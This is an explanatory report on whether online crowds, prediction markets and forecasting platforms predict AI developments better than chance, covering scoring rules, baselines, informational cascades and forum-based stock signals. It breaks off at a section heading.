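# Can informal online communities forecast AI developments better than chance?

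## Online crowds, their forecasts and what "better than chance" means

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) constantly make predictions about it online, such as which company's model will top a ranking next month, when a system will pass some hard test, or whether a product will cause a serious accident. Most of them are interested amateurs. An informal online community is any group that discusses or predicts events online without its members having been selected as experts. The term covers a Reddit thread as well as a website with written rules and thousands of logged probabilities. Whether such a group forecasts AI better than chance can be judged only by knowing what it left on record and which version of "chance" it has to beat, and the answer often depends on that version.

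### From loose talk to traded contracts

Communities differ most in how much structure they impose on a prediction. The loosest are Reddit (a network of topic forums), X (a feed of short posts), Hacker News (a link-sharing site popular with programmers) and LessWrong (a forum about reasoning and AI risk), where people can write predictions in any form. The site records the text, the time of posting and the votes or likes, but usually no probability, deadline or rule for deciding whether the prediction came true. A researcher has to turn "Agents will replace junior developers soon" into a claim with a date before scoring it, and two researchers may do that differently. The site also has no record of readers who thought the claim was nonsense and scrolled past.

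Outsiders therefore have to record the forecasts and check them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) attempts this for prominent public predictions about AI. By early September 2026 the site had logged 11 forecasts and settled five, of which one had come true (an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad). This low success rate is weak evidence, because five is a tiny number and the site sets out to log the most prominent predictions, which are hardly a fair sample.

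In a self-selected survey, a forum or newsletter asks each reader for a forecast that can be checked later, such as a 40% chance of some event by 2028. The survey misses everyone who does not answer, and people with strong feelings about AI are probably more likely to respond. Respondents also normally answer only once, without updating their forecasts, and face no penalty for being wrong.

A forecasting platform is a site where users give probabilities that the operator records and scores, with no betting. On Metaculus, probably the best known, each question has written resolution criteria. Users can revise their probabilities at any time, and according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* each prediction counts in proportion to how long it stood. The site publishes a "Community Prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Good Judgment Open, a similar platform, also keeps forecasters'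 written reasons. The number of forecasters per question varies a lot. On Metaculus' front page in June 2026, one question had 123 forecasters and another, about the Pope's travel plans, had four.

Platforms mostly leave out questions that nobody asked or answered. Users choose which questions to answer, so someone can earn a flattering score by picking easy ones, as *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) points out for Good Judgment Open. The remedy there was to compare each forecaster with others on the same question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that the questions on offer are also skewed, often toward what competitive forecasters find interesting. Some users are now AI agents, which held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament in August 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

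Prediction markets replace the stated probability with a price. A contract pays a fixed sum, say 100, if an event happens, and nothing otherwise. Buying at 30 makes sense only if you think the chance is above 30%, so the going price works as a rough collective probability. Some markets use play money. Hypermind (2026) has run one since 2014, in which every user starts with the same amount and gets no refills, and the best traders share yearly prizes of a few thousand euros. Its records contain the time, price and quantity of 981,180 trades, but not what the traders actually believed or why. Someone who thinks the price is about right has no reason to trade, and so does not appear in the records.

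Markets such as Kalshi, Polymarket and PredictIt keep the same kind of record, but their users bet real money. The platforms differ in who decides the outcome, according to *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026). Kalshi has a review committee, and PredictIt's operator decides alone. Polymarket relies on an outside system that leaves a proposed answer open to challenge for two hours and has a process for settling disputes.

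A market price weights opinions by money, so it can rest on few people. On Kalshi the median trade is 40 contracts, yet 0.15% of trades account for about 15% of all contracts traded, according to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026). Trading is also concentrated by topic. Hypermind cites estimates that sport makes up 75–90% of Kalshi's current volume and about 40% of Polymarket's. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* counted 2,821 markets on risks, mostly geopolitical, across the two exchanges, and the median one had attracted $82,000 in trades.

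### Scoring a probability

A single probability is almost never plainly right or wrong. If a crowd gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, the forecast may have been bad or the crowd may have been unlucky. Scores are therefore averaged over many questions.

The most common is the Brier score. For each question, take the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average:

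Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. Some published scores use a different scale. Hypermind adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score on a two-way question, so its 0.249 corresponds to about 0.125 here.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Metaculus calculates that moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains about 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity. Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe.

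The Brier and log scores can disagree, most of all over rare events. Jewson, in *The problem with the Brier score*, takes an event that happens one time in ten and compares a forecaster who always says 0% with one who always says 25%. The Brier score favors 0% (0.1000 against 0.1125, where lower is better), although that forecaster rules out something that happens regularly. The log score favors 25%. Jewson concluded that meteorologists should drop the Brier score. That seems too strong, since a Brier score is easy to break down into its causes, and one 0% forecast for an event that then happens does not ruin a forecaster's whole record. But the objection is strong for rare events such as serious AI accidents.

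A skill score compares a forecaster's result on either measure with that of a baseline, a simple rule that takes no insight to follow. The Brier version is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's. A skill score of 40% means the forecasts had 40% less error than the baseline, zero means they did no better, and a negative value means they did worse.

Each of these totals reflects two separate abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given 70% should happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. Crowds often do well on calibration. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes a study of about a million resolved questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold (a play-money market) and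 Metaculus. Events given p% happened about p% of the time, with some systematic errors in particular areas.

That is a real achievement, but good calibration doesn't show that forecasters can tell which events will happen. Someone who knows that it rains on one day in ten can forecast 10% every morning and be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. Something similar happens in the Kalshi data that Hypermind analyzed, where 88% of 347,373 markets were priced between 45% and 50% at their midpoint. Those events happened 45.8% of the time, against an average price of 47.5%, so the prices were decently calibrated but gave almost no information about which events would happen.

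The Brier score combines the two abilities in an exact way. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, sets out the standard breakdown, which for scores where lower is better reads:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the share of events that happened. It depends on the questions, and forecasters can't change it. Resolution is closely related to discrimination and grows as the forecaster sorts events into groups that turn out differently. Reliability, despite its name, is the calibration error, the average squared gap between the probability forecast for each group and how often events in it happened.

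### The ladder of baselines

The easiest baseline to beat is a flat guess, which gives 50% to a yes-or-no question or equal probabilities to each of several options. On Metaculus's Baseline score, a flat guess earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns +100. The average score on its yes-or-no questions was +13 as of November 2023. Metaculus calls the flat guess "pretty easy to beat" in its explanation of the design. It is easy to beat because most questions, such as "Will this company release a new model by March?", have a likelier answer that is obvious to anyone who has followed the news even briefly.

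A harder benchmark to beat is the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If the answer is "yes" one time in ten, always forecasting 10% gives a Brier score of 0.09, which looks much better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The guide to checking weather forecasts from CAWCR, an Australian weather-research body, notes that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score with no real skill. With AI, the difficulty is deciding which past events to count. A question about the first system to do something has no obvious list of earlier cases, and two sensible people may choose different lists.

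The next benchmark is "no change", which forecasters also call the status quo or persistence. For yes-or-no questions it usually means answering "no". Hypermind tested it on its own markets and found that always betting on "no" scored 0.38 (on the ordinary scale), worse than the 0.25 for chance, even though 62% of these questions did end in "no". The company took this as a sign that its questions were hard. But this benchmark is easier to beat than it seems, because it assumes 100% certainty every time. Giving each event a 38% chance would have scored about 0.24. Hypermind's own 0.11 on those questions is still much better, though it is an average over every day a market was open, including the last days, when the answer may have been nearly settled.

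For anything that grows, a forecast that the trend will continue is harder to beat than a forecast of no change. Suppose the best score on an AI test has risen by about ten points a year. A crowd that predicts a higher score next year easily beats the no-change forecast, but anyone could make the same prediction by extending the trend.

Simple statistical models, like trend lines, can forecast very well. Goel, Reeves and colleagues, in *Prediction Without Markets* (2010), compared markets with polls and simple models across thousands of sporting events and films. They found that the Las Vegas betting market for professional football was only 3% more accurate than a model with two or three inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* objects that the film comparison left markets little to add, because the simple model already included the size of the release and how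 many people wanted to see it. Crowds may also have little room to beat chance in sport, if most of the remaining uncertainty is luck. The same essay estimates that prediction markets on sport beat always saying 50% by only 0.04 Brier points.

Expert forecasts are even harder to beat, and elections offer the cleanest comparison between crowds and experts. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), Kalshi and Polymarket had better Brier scores than the professional poll-based models in every state covered. Other experts are people with a track record, such as superforecasters, whom organizers pick for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

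The newest alternative to online crowds is the AI forecaster, a language model that gives probabilities for future events, usually with the help of search and prompting software. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison rests on an extrapolation. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a similar result from a more direct contest, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's scale, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general-purpose chatbots are only about six months behind the specialized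 systems. A crowd that is less accurate than these systems may still have useful information, but there is no longer an obvious reason to consult it first.

On ForecastBench's market questions, AI forecasters see the current market price, so some of their accuracy may come from the crowd. *The copier line*, an analysis from August 2026, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested there demonstrably beat the price it was shown, and that most did demonstrably worse.

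### A crowd that ranks well and scores badly

To illustrate how baselines differ with an invented example, suppose a crowd forecasts 20 events, two of which happen. It gives 60% to each of those two and 30% to each of the other 18. The squared error is 0.4² = 0.16 for each event that happens and 0.3² = 0.09 for each that doesn't, so the Brier score is (2 × 0.16 + 18 × 0.09) / 20 = 0.097.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Log score | Skill against always 50% | Skill against always 10% |
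| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 10% | 0.090 | −0.325 | 64% | 0% |
| The crowd | 0.097 | −0.372 | 61% | −8% |
| Always 20% | 0.100 | −0.362 | 60% | −11% |
| Always 0% | 0.100 | −∞ | 60% | −11% |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | −0.693 | 0% | −178% |

The crowd's Brier score of 0.097 is 61% lower than the score from forecasting 50% on every question. But the crowd has negative skill against the base rate, since forecasting 10% on all twenty questions would have scored 0.09. Its forecasts were still informative, because they ranked both true events above all the false ones. In the breakdown of the Brier score, uncertainty is 0.09 and resolution is also 0.09, the highest it can be, so the two cancel and the whole 0.097 is calibration error. The crowd expected between six and seven events when only two happened. Lowering its forecasts to correct for this habit would have made them very useful.

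The 10% baseline also has an unfair advantage, since nobody knew beforehand that exactly two events would happen. A forecaster who had guessed a base rate of 20% would have narrowly lost to the crowd on the Brier score and narrowly beaten it on the log score. When results are this close, whether the crowd beats the baseline can depend on the choice of score and on how well the baseline forecaster guessed the base rate.

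Cruder measures hide all of this. One common method counts a forecast as correct if it put more than 50% on what happened. By that count the crowd gets 20 out of 20, and a rule of always saying "no" gets 18. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) uses a measure of this type to compare markets in the 2024 American elections, and ranks PredictIt, much the smallest of the three, above Kalshi and Polymarket. That ranking is compatible with the two larger exchanges' good Brier scores against polling models, because a forecast can be on the right side of 50% without giving an accurate probability.

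### How many questions it takes to rule out luck

A casual observer of a forum might collect about 20 questions, which is too few for most purposes. A community that answers 12 of 20 yes-or-no questions correctly has done no better than someone flipping a coin would do about 25% of the time. With the same success rate over 100 questions, that figure falls to about 3%. The variation in success rate due to chance shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a smaller edge takes far more of them. A community that is right 55% of the time needs about 400 questions to stand out as clearly as one that is right 60% of the time does after 100.

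Telling two decent forecasters apart is harder still. MacKay imagines a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event competing with one whose probabilities are always off by ten percentage points, on questions where the true probability is close to 50%. The worse forecaster still wins about 16% of the time over 100 questions and about 2% of the time over 400. MacKay also describes winning a World Cup prediction contest among mathematicians by 0.002 points over 64 matches. The runner-up had submitted bookmakers' odds, and MacKay attributed the win to luck.

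By MacKay's formula, luck typically shifts the gap between the invented crowd's score and the base rate's by up to 0.055. That is about eight times the actual gap of 0.007, so the crowd's loss to the 10% rule means very little. The ranking is better evidence, because someone picking two of the 20 events at random would pick both that happened only once in 190 tries on average.

All these figures assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI often are not. If ten of them depend on whether one company ships one model on time, they are closer to a single question asked ten times. Metaculus therefore gives highly correlated questions less weight in its tournaments.

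Searching many forecasters for a good one can also turn up people who were only lucky. If 200 people flip coins to answer ten questions, about two of them will get nine or more right, and on a forum those two will look skilled. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) warns that prizes for the top three in a contest of that size may reward luck as much as skill. The strongest of the 527 results in *The copier line* had a p-value of 0.004. That would be impressive for a forecaster tested alone, but luck should produce about two p-values that low in 527 tests. The forecaster, a system from the company Cassi, still deserves some attention because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled it out weeks before this search.

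One view is that pooling many people's guesses recovers a good part of the information scattered among them. Another is that people repeat a popular post or a market price once they can see it, so a thousand forecasts may contain little more information than the first few. A third is that accuracy depends mostly on the rules, since the same people may forecast well or badly depending on whether anyone keeps score, how clearly the questions are written and how mistakes are penalized.

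## Three views of what online crowds know

### Crowds know something

The core of this view comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of the practical knowledge in an economy never reaches any central authority because it is scattered among individuals. A shipper knows which boat will sail half empty, and a property agent knows of a bargain that will be gone within days. Prices let strangers use this knowledge. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarcer, its price rises and users all over the world economize on it, though hardly any of them know the cause.

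Economists who favor prediction markets apply the same reasoning to events. Suppose a contract on "this lab releases a new model by June" trades at 40. A trader who notices an unfamiliar model name in the lab's public code and puts the chance at 70% can expect to profit by buying. Buying pushes the price up, and the trader has a reason to continue until it nears 70 or the money runs out. Others can then see the new price without knowing who bought or why. On a forum, the same trader would get no reward for posting the discovery, and readers would have little help telling it from the guesses around it.

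Optimists have long expected prediction markets to become more accurate as the number of bettors grows. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, calls them "information markets" in which bettors supply the information. As Asterisk recounts, the early trials inside Google, Microsoft and the intelligence services were all small, so the theory has only recently been tested on markets with billions of dollars in monthly volume.

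Those larger markets have matched professional forecasters on economic statistics. Fortune (2026) describes a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in which Kalshi's errors on inflation and unemployment were almost the same as those of the Bloomberg consensus, which pools professional economists' forecasts. In Kalshi's own study, its average error on inflation was 40.1% below the consensus between February 2023 and mid-2025. The working paper deserves more weight because Kalshi has an obvious interest in its own result, but even matching professionals is far better than chance.

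The broadest evidence comes from the study of about a million questions that Tabarrok endorsed. A Tel Aviv University team led by Michael Gilead published it in *PNAS* in October 2026. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language news report, the team collected 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts covered ten years and twelve domains, from elections to technology, and were made from a few hours to several years ahead.

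Probabilities already closely matched outcomes (good calibration) a quarter of the way through a contract's life, when most of the relevant information had yet to appear. Forecasts became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because participants got better at separating events that would happen from events that wouldn't, which is the discrimination part of the Brier breakdown. *The knowability of the future*, a preprint of what appears to be the same study, concludes that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published summary is more careful and adds that the platforms offer no certainty about individual events.

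The averages also hide consistent biases. Forecasters gave probabilities that were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for events involving elections. AI questions mostly belong under technology, so the crowd's forecasts for new AI products or capabilities are probably somewhat too high. NEWSru.co.il reports the direction of the bias but not its size, and the technology category covers much besides AI, so the result supports lowering such forecasts but doesn't show by how much.

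Economics blogger Nicholas Decker objected that calibration is the wrong test, since a forecaster who knows only the base rate can pass it. His argument is better than the opposite position, which Kalshi has an interest in defending. When Vanderbilt researchers used the Brier score and a version of the log score to evaluate political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 American campaign, a Kalshi spokesman replied that calibration was the proper measure, according to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*

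Even so, the markets did well on Decker's harder test. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) compares their Brier scores with those of outside forecasts. The markets consistently beat all of them except sports-betting odds, which are themselves market prices. In geopolitics, they also beat ViEWS, a forecast of combat deaths from Uppsala University. This is a blog post, and its results depend heavily on which outside forecasts are used, but it comes closer to what the optimists need to show than any calibration chart does.

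How far to trust a price also depends on its subject and date. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Nam Anh Le examined 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, and estimated for each subject and time horizon how far prices were from the true frequencies. The estimate takes the form of a slope, b, that converts a price p into a corrected probability:

corrected probability = p^b / (p^b + (1 − p)^b)

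A slope of 1 means prices can be read directly as probabilities. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, so favorites win more often than their prices imply, and a slope below 1 means prices are too extreme. The table applies Le's Kalshi slopes to a contract trading at 70 cents.

| Subject | Last hour | Two days to a week before | More than a month before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politics | 76% | 83% | 81% |
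| Sports | 72% | 71% | 81% |
| Crypto | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 64% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 67% | 71% | 69% |

Prices more than a month out were too close to 50% in every subject except entertainment. Political prices had this bias at almost every horizon, and it also appeared on Polymarket. Le suggests that committed partisans on both sides bet against each other and keep the price near the middle. Weather prices were too far from 50% in the last two days, which Le attributes to traders overreacting to meteorologists' forecasts. Sports prices were close to right in the final days, perhaps because scores, injuries and statistics are public and constantly updated.

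Technology isn't one of Le's six subjects. On Polymarket, contracts on technology launches fall into a leftover group, along with celebrity events and internet jokes, that makes up 42.5% of the exchange's markets. AI questions could plausibly behave like those on politics, because they have two convinced camps, or like those on weather, because a stream of announcements invites overreaction. Le also measures a different fault from the one the Tel Aviv team found in technology, since prices can be too close to 50% and still lean toward "yes" overall.

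The optimists' argument does not require everyone in the crowd to be well informed, and on Polymarket most people apparently are not. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) summarizes work by Theis Ingerslev Jensen and co-authors, who attribute the market's accuracy to about 3% of its traders. The other traders' losses, in effect, pay this informed minority to keep looking for information. This is compatible with Hayek's view, but it limits how far the argument extends to forums, where nothing transfers influence from the uninformed majority to the informed minority.

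### Crowds repeat themselves

A more skeptical view holds that most online opinion is copied. The best-known mechanism is the informational cascade, which the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). A cascade begins when a person does better by imitating earlier people than by following their own information. That person's choice then gives later people no new information.

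In a hypothetical forum, users post in turn on whether a lab will release its next model by June. The chance is 50% before anyone has evidence. Each user has a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and can see earlier answers but not the hints behind them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, users follow their own hint.

1. Ana's hint points to "yes", so Ana posts "yes". Everyone can work out what the hint was.
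2. Ben's hint also points to "yes", and Ben posts "yes". Had it pointed to "no", the two hints would have canceled out and Ben would have posted "no", so readers can work out this hint too.
3. Chloe's hint points to "no". Two hints for "yes" and one for "no" still leave a 70% chance of "yes", so Chloe posts "yes".
4. Dev realizes that Chloe would have posted "yes" whatever the hint. Dev therefore learns nothing from Chloe's post, faces the same choice and also posts "yes". So does everyone after Dev.

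Even if a thousand people in the thread end up saying "yes", their answers contain only two hints' worth of evidence, so the chance that "yes" is correct is about 84%. If the first two hints disagree, the process starts again with the next two users. Two hints in a row are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so the thread settles on the wrong answer in 9 cases out of 58, or about 16%. Adding more users doesn't help. If 101 people had each answered from their own hint without seeing the others' answers, the majority would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

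The theory is uncomfortable because everybody in the example reasons correctly. Its weak spot is that a cascade resting on two hints breaks easily. A user whose source is right 90% of the time and points to "no" should ignore the thread and say "no".

The problem also depends on people posting only a yes or no. If Chloe had to post a probability, she would post 70%, but she would have posted 93% if her hint had been "yes". Dev could then work out what her hint was, and it would add to what the group knows. Likes and upvotes are as crude as a "yes", and many sites show popular posts first, which gives the earliest votes extra weight.

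Forecasts can also be well calibrated during a cascade. A reader who understood the thread would forecast 84% and, over many such threads, would be right 84% of the time. The *PNAS* result therefore can't refute the claim that members of a crowd echo one another. A better test is whether accuracy improves as more people join.

*How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), by Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues, reports the standard experiment on what happens when people see each other's estimates. The researchers asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as its population density or the number of murders in a year, and paid them for accuracy. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, some saw none of the others' answers, some saw the group's average and some saw every individual estimate.

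The students who saw other people's answers moved toward them, which narrowed the range of guesses but did not improve the group's collective estimate. The truth more often ended up at the edge of the range or outside it, so an observer who took agreement as a sign of knowledge would have been misled. The students made the same mistake and became more confident as they converged.

The experiment was small, and participants couldn't bring in new facts, whereas online forecasters can post links that change other people's minds for good reasons. *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), by Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, also complicates that result. Exchanging estimates improved a group's collective answer when everyone had similar influence, but could worsen it when a few central people dominated. Social media feeds look much more like the second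 case, because a few accounts have most of the followers.

Evidence from actual forecasting is consistent with Lorenz's result. *Predicting progress* describes a three-year tournament in which 520 participants forecast trends such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide levels. Seeing a diverse set of other people's predictions did not improve accuracy.

Skeptics also argue that online forecasts miss most of the people who find AI dull or overblown. Enthusiasts and alarmists disagree about whether AI is good, but both tend to expect major advances soon. Hype can then look like consensus even if nobody copies anyone. The Tel Aviv team's finding that crowds overrate technology events fits this account, but it has other explanations. For instance, launches often slip, and people may underestimate delays even without hype.

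Another problem is that people forecast whatever is in the news. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports that markets now take bets on disease outbreaks and on AI, and that researchers question their accuracy. Suppose the first reports of an outbreak push the odds of a pandemic from 2% to 20%, and the odds then drop to 5%. The drop alone wouldn't prove that 20% was wrong, because prices should change as facts come in. But people who check a market only when the story is in the headlines see its price when traders know least.

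### The rules decide

Another group of researchers thinks that whether a crowd is wise depends on the crowd, as it does with committees. In *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004), the journalist James Surowiecki named four conditions under which a crowd judges well. Its members need diverse opinions, each based on some private information or at least their own reading of the facts. They need independence, so that the people around them don't determine their opinions. They need decentralization, so that they can draw on local or specialized knowledge. Finally, the crowd needs aggregation, a way to combine private judgments into a collective one.

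A large AI thread on Reddit does reasonably well on decentralization, since programmers, investors and students all post there. It fails on aggregation because votes measure approval and nobody computes a probability. Independence is poor for the reasons already given, and diversity is doubtful. A betting market has an excellent method of aggregation, but its users all see the price, so their judgments aren't fully independent. Surowiecki's conditions already account for much of the skeptics' case. Lorenz and colleagues showed the effects of losing independence, and someone who attributes a crowd's accuracy to its rules would respond by changing what people see.

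The psychologist Philip Tetlock reached a similar position by studying experts. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, and began to wonder what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock then collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 experts over about two decades and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the average expert did little better than chance. These experts had knowledge and prestige, but they worked in fields where predictions were rarely checked, and where a pundit could avoid being proved wrong by saying only that something "could well happen".

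Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers went on to build the opposite environment, a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence agencies. The argument for this design doesn't depend on forecasters being experts. A written question with a deadline stops people from reinterpreting their forecasts afterwards, and a probability shows how sure they are. Scoring penalizes exaggeration, and quick feedback shows people whether they exaggerate. People who can revise their forecasts at any time have a reason to keep following the news.

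*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes an experiment that tested part of the argument. Researchers randomly assigned forecasters to prediction markets or "prediction polls", which deals with the objection that different sites attract different people. In the polls, people state probabilities, update them as often as they like, earn rewards for accuracy and get quick feedback. The best polls, combined with the best methods of aggregation, often matched the markets and sometimes beat them. This is strong evidence that market prices aren't the only way to pool what people know. But both methods are structured forecasting, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much better either is than an ordinary forum.

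Metaculus applies the same principles to a public website. Its *Less Noise, More Truth* credits the site's results to evidence, sound reasoning and strong incentives to seek the truth. It also points out that the site's Community Prediction on average gives higher probabilities than individual users do to events that end up happening. Pooling forecasts tends to produce that advantage almost automatically, so it doesn't show that users learned anything from the rules. Later users can also see the Community Prediction and copy it.

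The more serious challenge is that the rules may work mainly by finding talented people. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), co-written by Mellers and Tetlock, finds that markets and polls are equally good at identifying elite forecasters. Those forecasters kept their advantage in both systems, and the paper advises managers to use small, select crowds. That is good advice for a company with money to spend, but a select crowd is no longer an informal community. *Predicting progress* likewise traced accuracy in its tournament partly to a personal trait, intellectual humility, which means awareness of the limits of one's knowledge. Humble participants updated their forecasts more often and judged their own uncertainty better. Rules can reward those habits but may not be able to create them.

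Design details still matter a good deal for a given group of people. The same comparison found that a market with an automated market maker, software that always offers to trade at a quoted price, was more accurate than one in which buyers had to wait for sellers. The gain was largest on questions with little activity, which include many niche AI questions.

### Where the views part

The three camps disagree most about unscored talk. Skeptics expect it to follow attention, so that a forum is most excited about a product or stock after the news has broken. Followers of Hayek hope that some private knowledge leaks out anyway, since people like to show off what they know. Researchers can check these views against thousands of dated posts on WallStreetBets, a Reddit stock forum. Those who credit the rules would expect such posts to predict very little until someone attaches a date and a probability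 to each claim.

For AI progress, the disagreement is about whether a crowd can forecast better than simply extrapolating the trend. Optimists think that people who use the systems, read the papers and hear rumors of new methods will notice when progress is about to speed up or slow down. Skeptics think that the crowd will extrapolate the trend and adjust for the latest headline. Forecasts made during steady progress can't show who is right, because under either view they would be close to the trend. Sudden accelerations and stalls are more informative, but they are rare.

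The evidence on money is the most developed, and it goes against the stronger claims for betting. Decker used the fact that traders tend to put much of their winnings into the kinds of market they already trade. Given the odds, winning is mostly luck, so some markets receive extra money for reasons unrelated to how predictable they are. Decker found that this extra money changed neither prices nor accuracy in the short run, but says that traders may still invest in better forecasts beforehand if they expect a large market. Le's results also give little support to the idea that bigger bets are better informed. In Kalshi's political markets, prices on trades of more than 100 contracts were further from the true frequencies than prices on single-contract trades, although Polymarket showed no clear difference.

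Play money appears to work about as well as real money. Hypermind reports that its play-money market matched Polymarket and Kalshi on Brier score and calibration when it scored all three the same way. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, cites an experiment from more than 20 years ago with a similar result. Servan-Schreiber founded Hypermind, so these sources are not independent, but a comparison from another field is consistent with them. *Predicting replicability* pools 103 cases in which researchers forecast whether a published finding would hold up in a repeat study. Markets picked the right side 73% of the time and simple surveys 66%, and the two sets of forecasts were almost equally correlated with the results (0.58 and 0.56). Both were about ten percentage points too optimistic. Markets may therefore be slightly more accurate than surveys,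 but betting did not remove the researchers' shared optimism.

Rare events such as serious AI incidents are difficult for every camp. Feedback, which is central to Tetlock's account, hardly exists when the answer is almost always "no". Suppose the true chance of some kind of accident is 1% and a crowd says 2%. Over 100 questions, the crowd's forecast implies two accidents on average and the true rate implies one, a difference too small to tell from luck. A single frightening story could also push the crowd's forecast far above either figure. Optimists can reply that people inside companies often know about a weakness before the public does, though whether that knowledge reaches a forecast depends on their willingness to trade or post.

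Cascade theory suggests that an existing forum could easily improve its forecasts by asking for probabilities and hiding other people's answers until each user has given one. Lorenz's experiment supports hiding the answers, since the first guesses, which people made without seeing anyone else's, were as good as any that followed. Neither change would bring in people who never visit the forum, and if accuracy comes mostly from a few talented forecasters, better rules would mainly help the site identify them.

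## Whether posts on forums and social media predict share prices

Share prices make it possible to score online posts that weren't written as formal forecasts. Researchers can compare a time-stamped post praising a company with the company's share price a day, a month and a quarter later, without having to interpret vague timing such as "soon". Investor forums are therefore probably the best-studied informal communities online. Most of the results are discouraging. A few communities did seem able to predict prices for a while, but the most famous of them seemed to do so for only one very good month.

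### Turning posts into a trading signal

Researchers first have to work out which company a post is about. Users normally write a ticker, the short code a share trades under, but some tickers, such as ALL, IT and NOW, are also ordinary words. A dollar sign in front would show that the word is a ticker, but people often leave it out. Buz and de Melo (2021), in *Should You Take Investment Advice From WallStreetBets?*, found it on only 13.4% of the forum's mentions of the video game retailer GameStop.

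Researchers then label each post as bullish (expecting a rise), bearish (expecting a fall) or neutral. A crude method counts words such as "buy" and subtracts phrases such as "not buy". A better one trains a language model on posts that people have labeled by hand. *Is there good investment advice on r/wallstreetbets?* (Wildi, 2024), an Oxford master's thesis, did this with 4,000 posts. The model labeled 69.2% of the test posts correctly, against about 41% for always guessing the most common label. When a second person checked a sample of the hand labels, 10–15% of the posts had no clear answer. Labeling errors make any real link between posts and prices harder to detect, so a weak result may partly reflect poor labeling.

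The share's later return then needs comparing with what anyone could have expected. The simplest method subtracts the market's return from the share's. A more careful one allows for the fact that some shares routinely swing more than the market:

share's return = α + β × market's return + ε

Here β is how far the share usually moves when the market moves 1%, α is its usual drift, and ε is the abnormal return, which is the rest of the share's return. If a share has a β of 1.5 and no drift, and the market rises 2%, the share should rise 3%. If it rises 5%, the abnormal return is 2%. Wildi estimated α and β from each share's previous 180 days. Other researchers compare each share with companies of similar size, valuation and recent performance.

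The researcher can now buy the shares with the most bullish posts and short those with the most bearish. (Shorting a share means borrowing and selling it, in the hope of buying it back at a lower price.) If the posts carry no information, the two groups should have the same abnormal return on average. Many papers instead use a regression, which makes a similar comparison while holding constant other things that move prices, such as that day's news.

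Any gap in returns between the groups still has to cover the cost of trading. If bullish shares beat bearish ones by 0.08% the next day, a trader who replaces the whole portfolio daily at a cost of 0.1% each time loses money even though the signal is real. Most of that cost is the difference between buying and selling prices. A signal that builds up over three months is much more useful because the trader pays this cost only once.

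### How a worthless signal can look good

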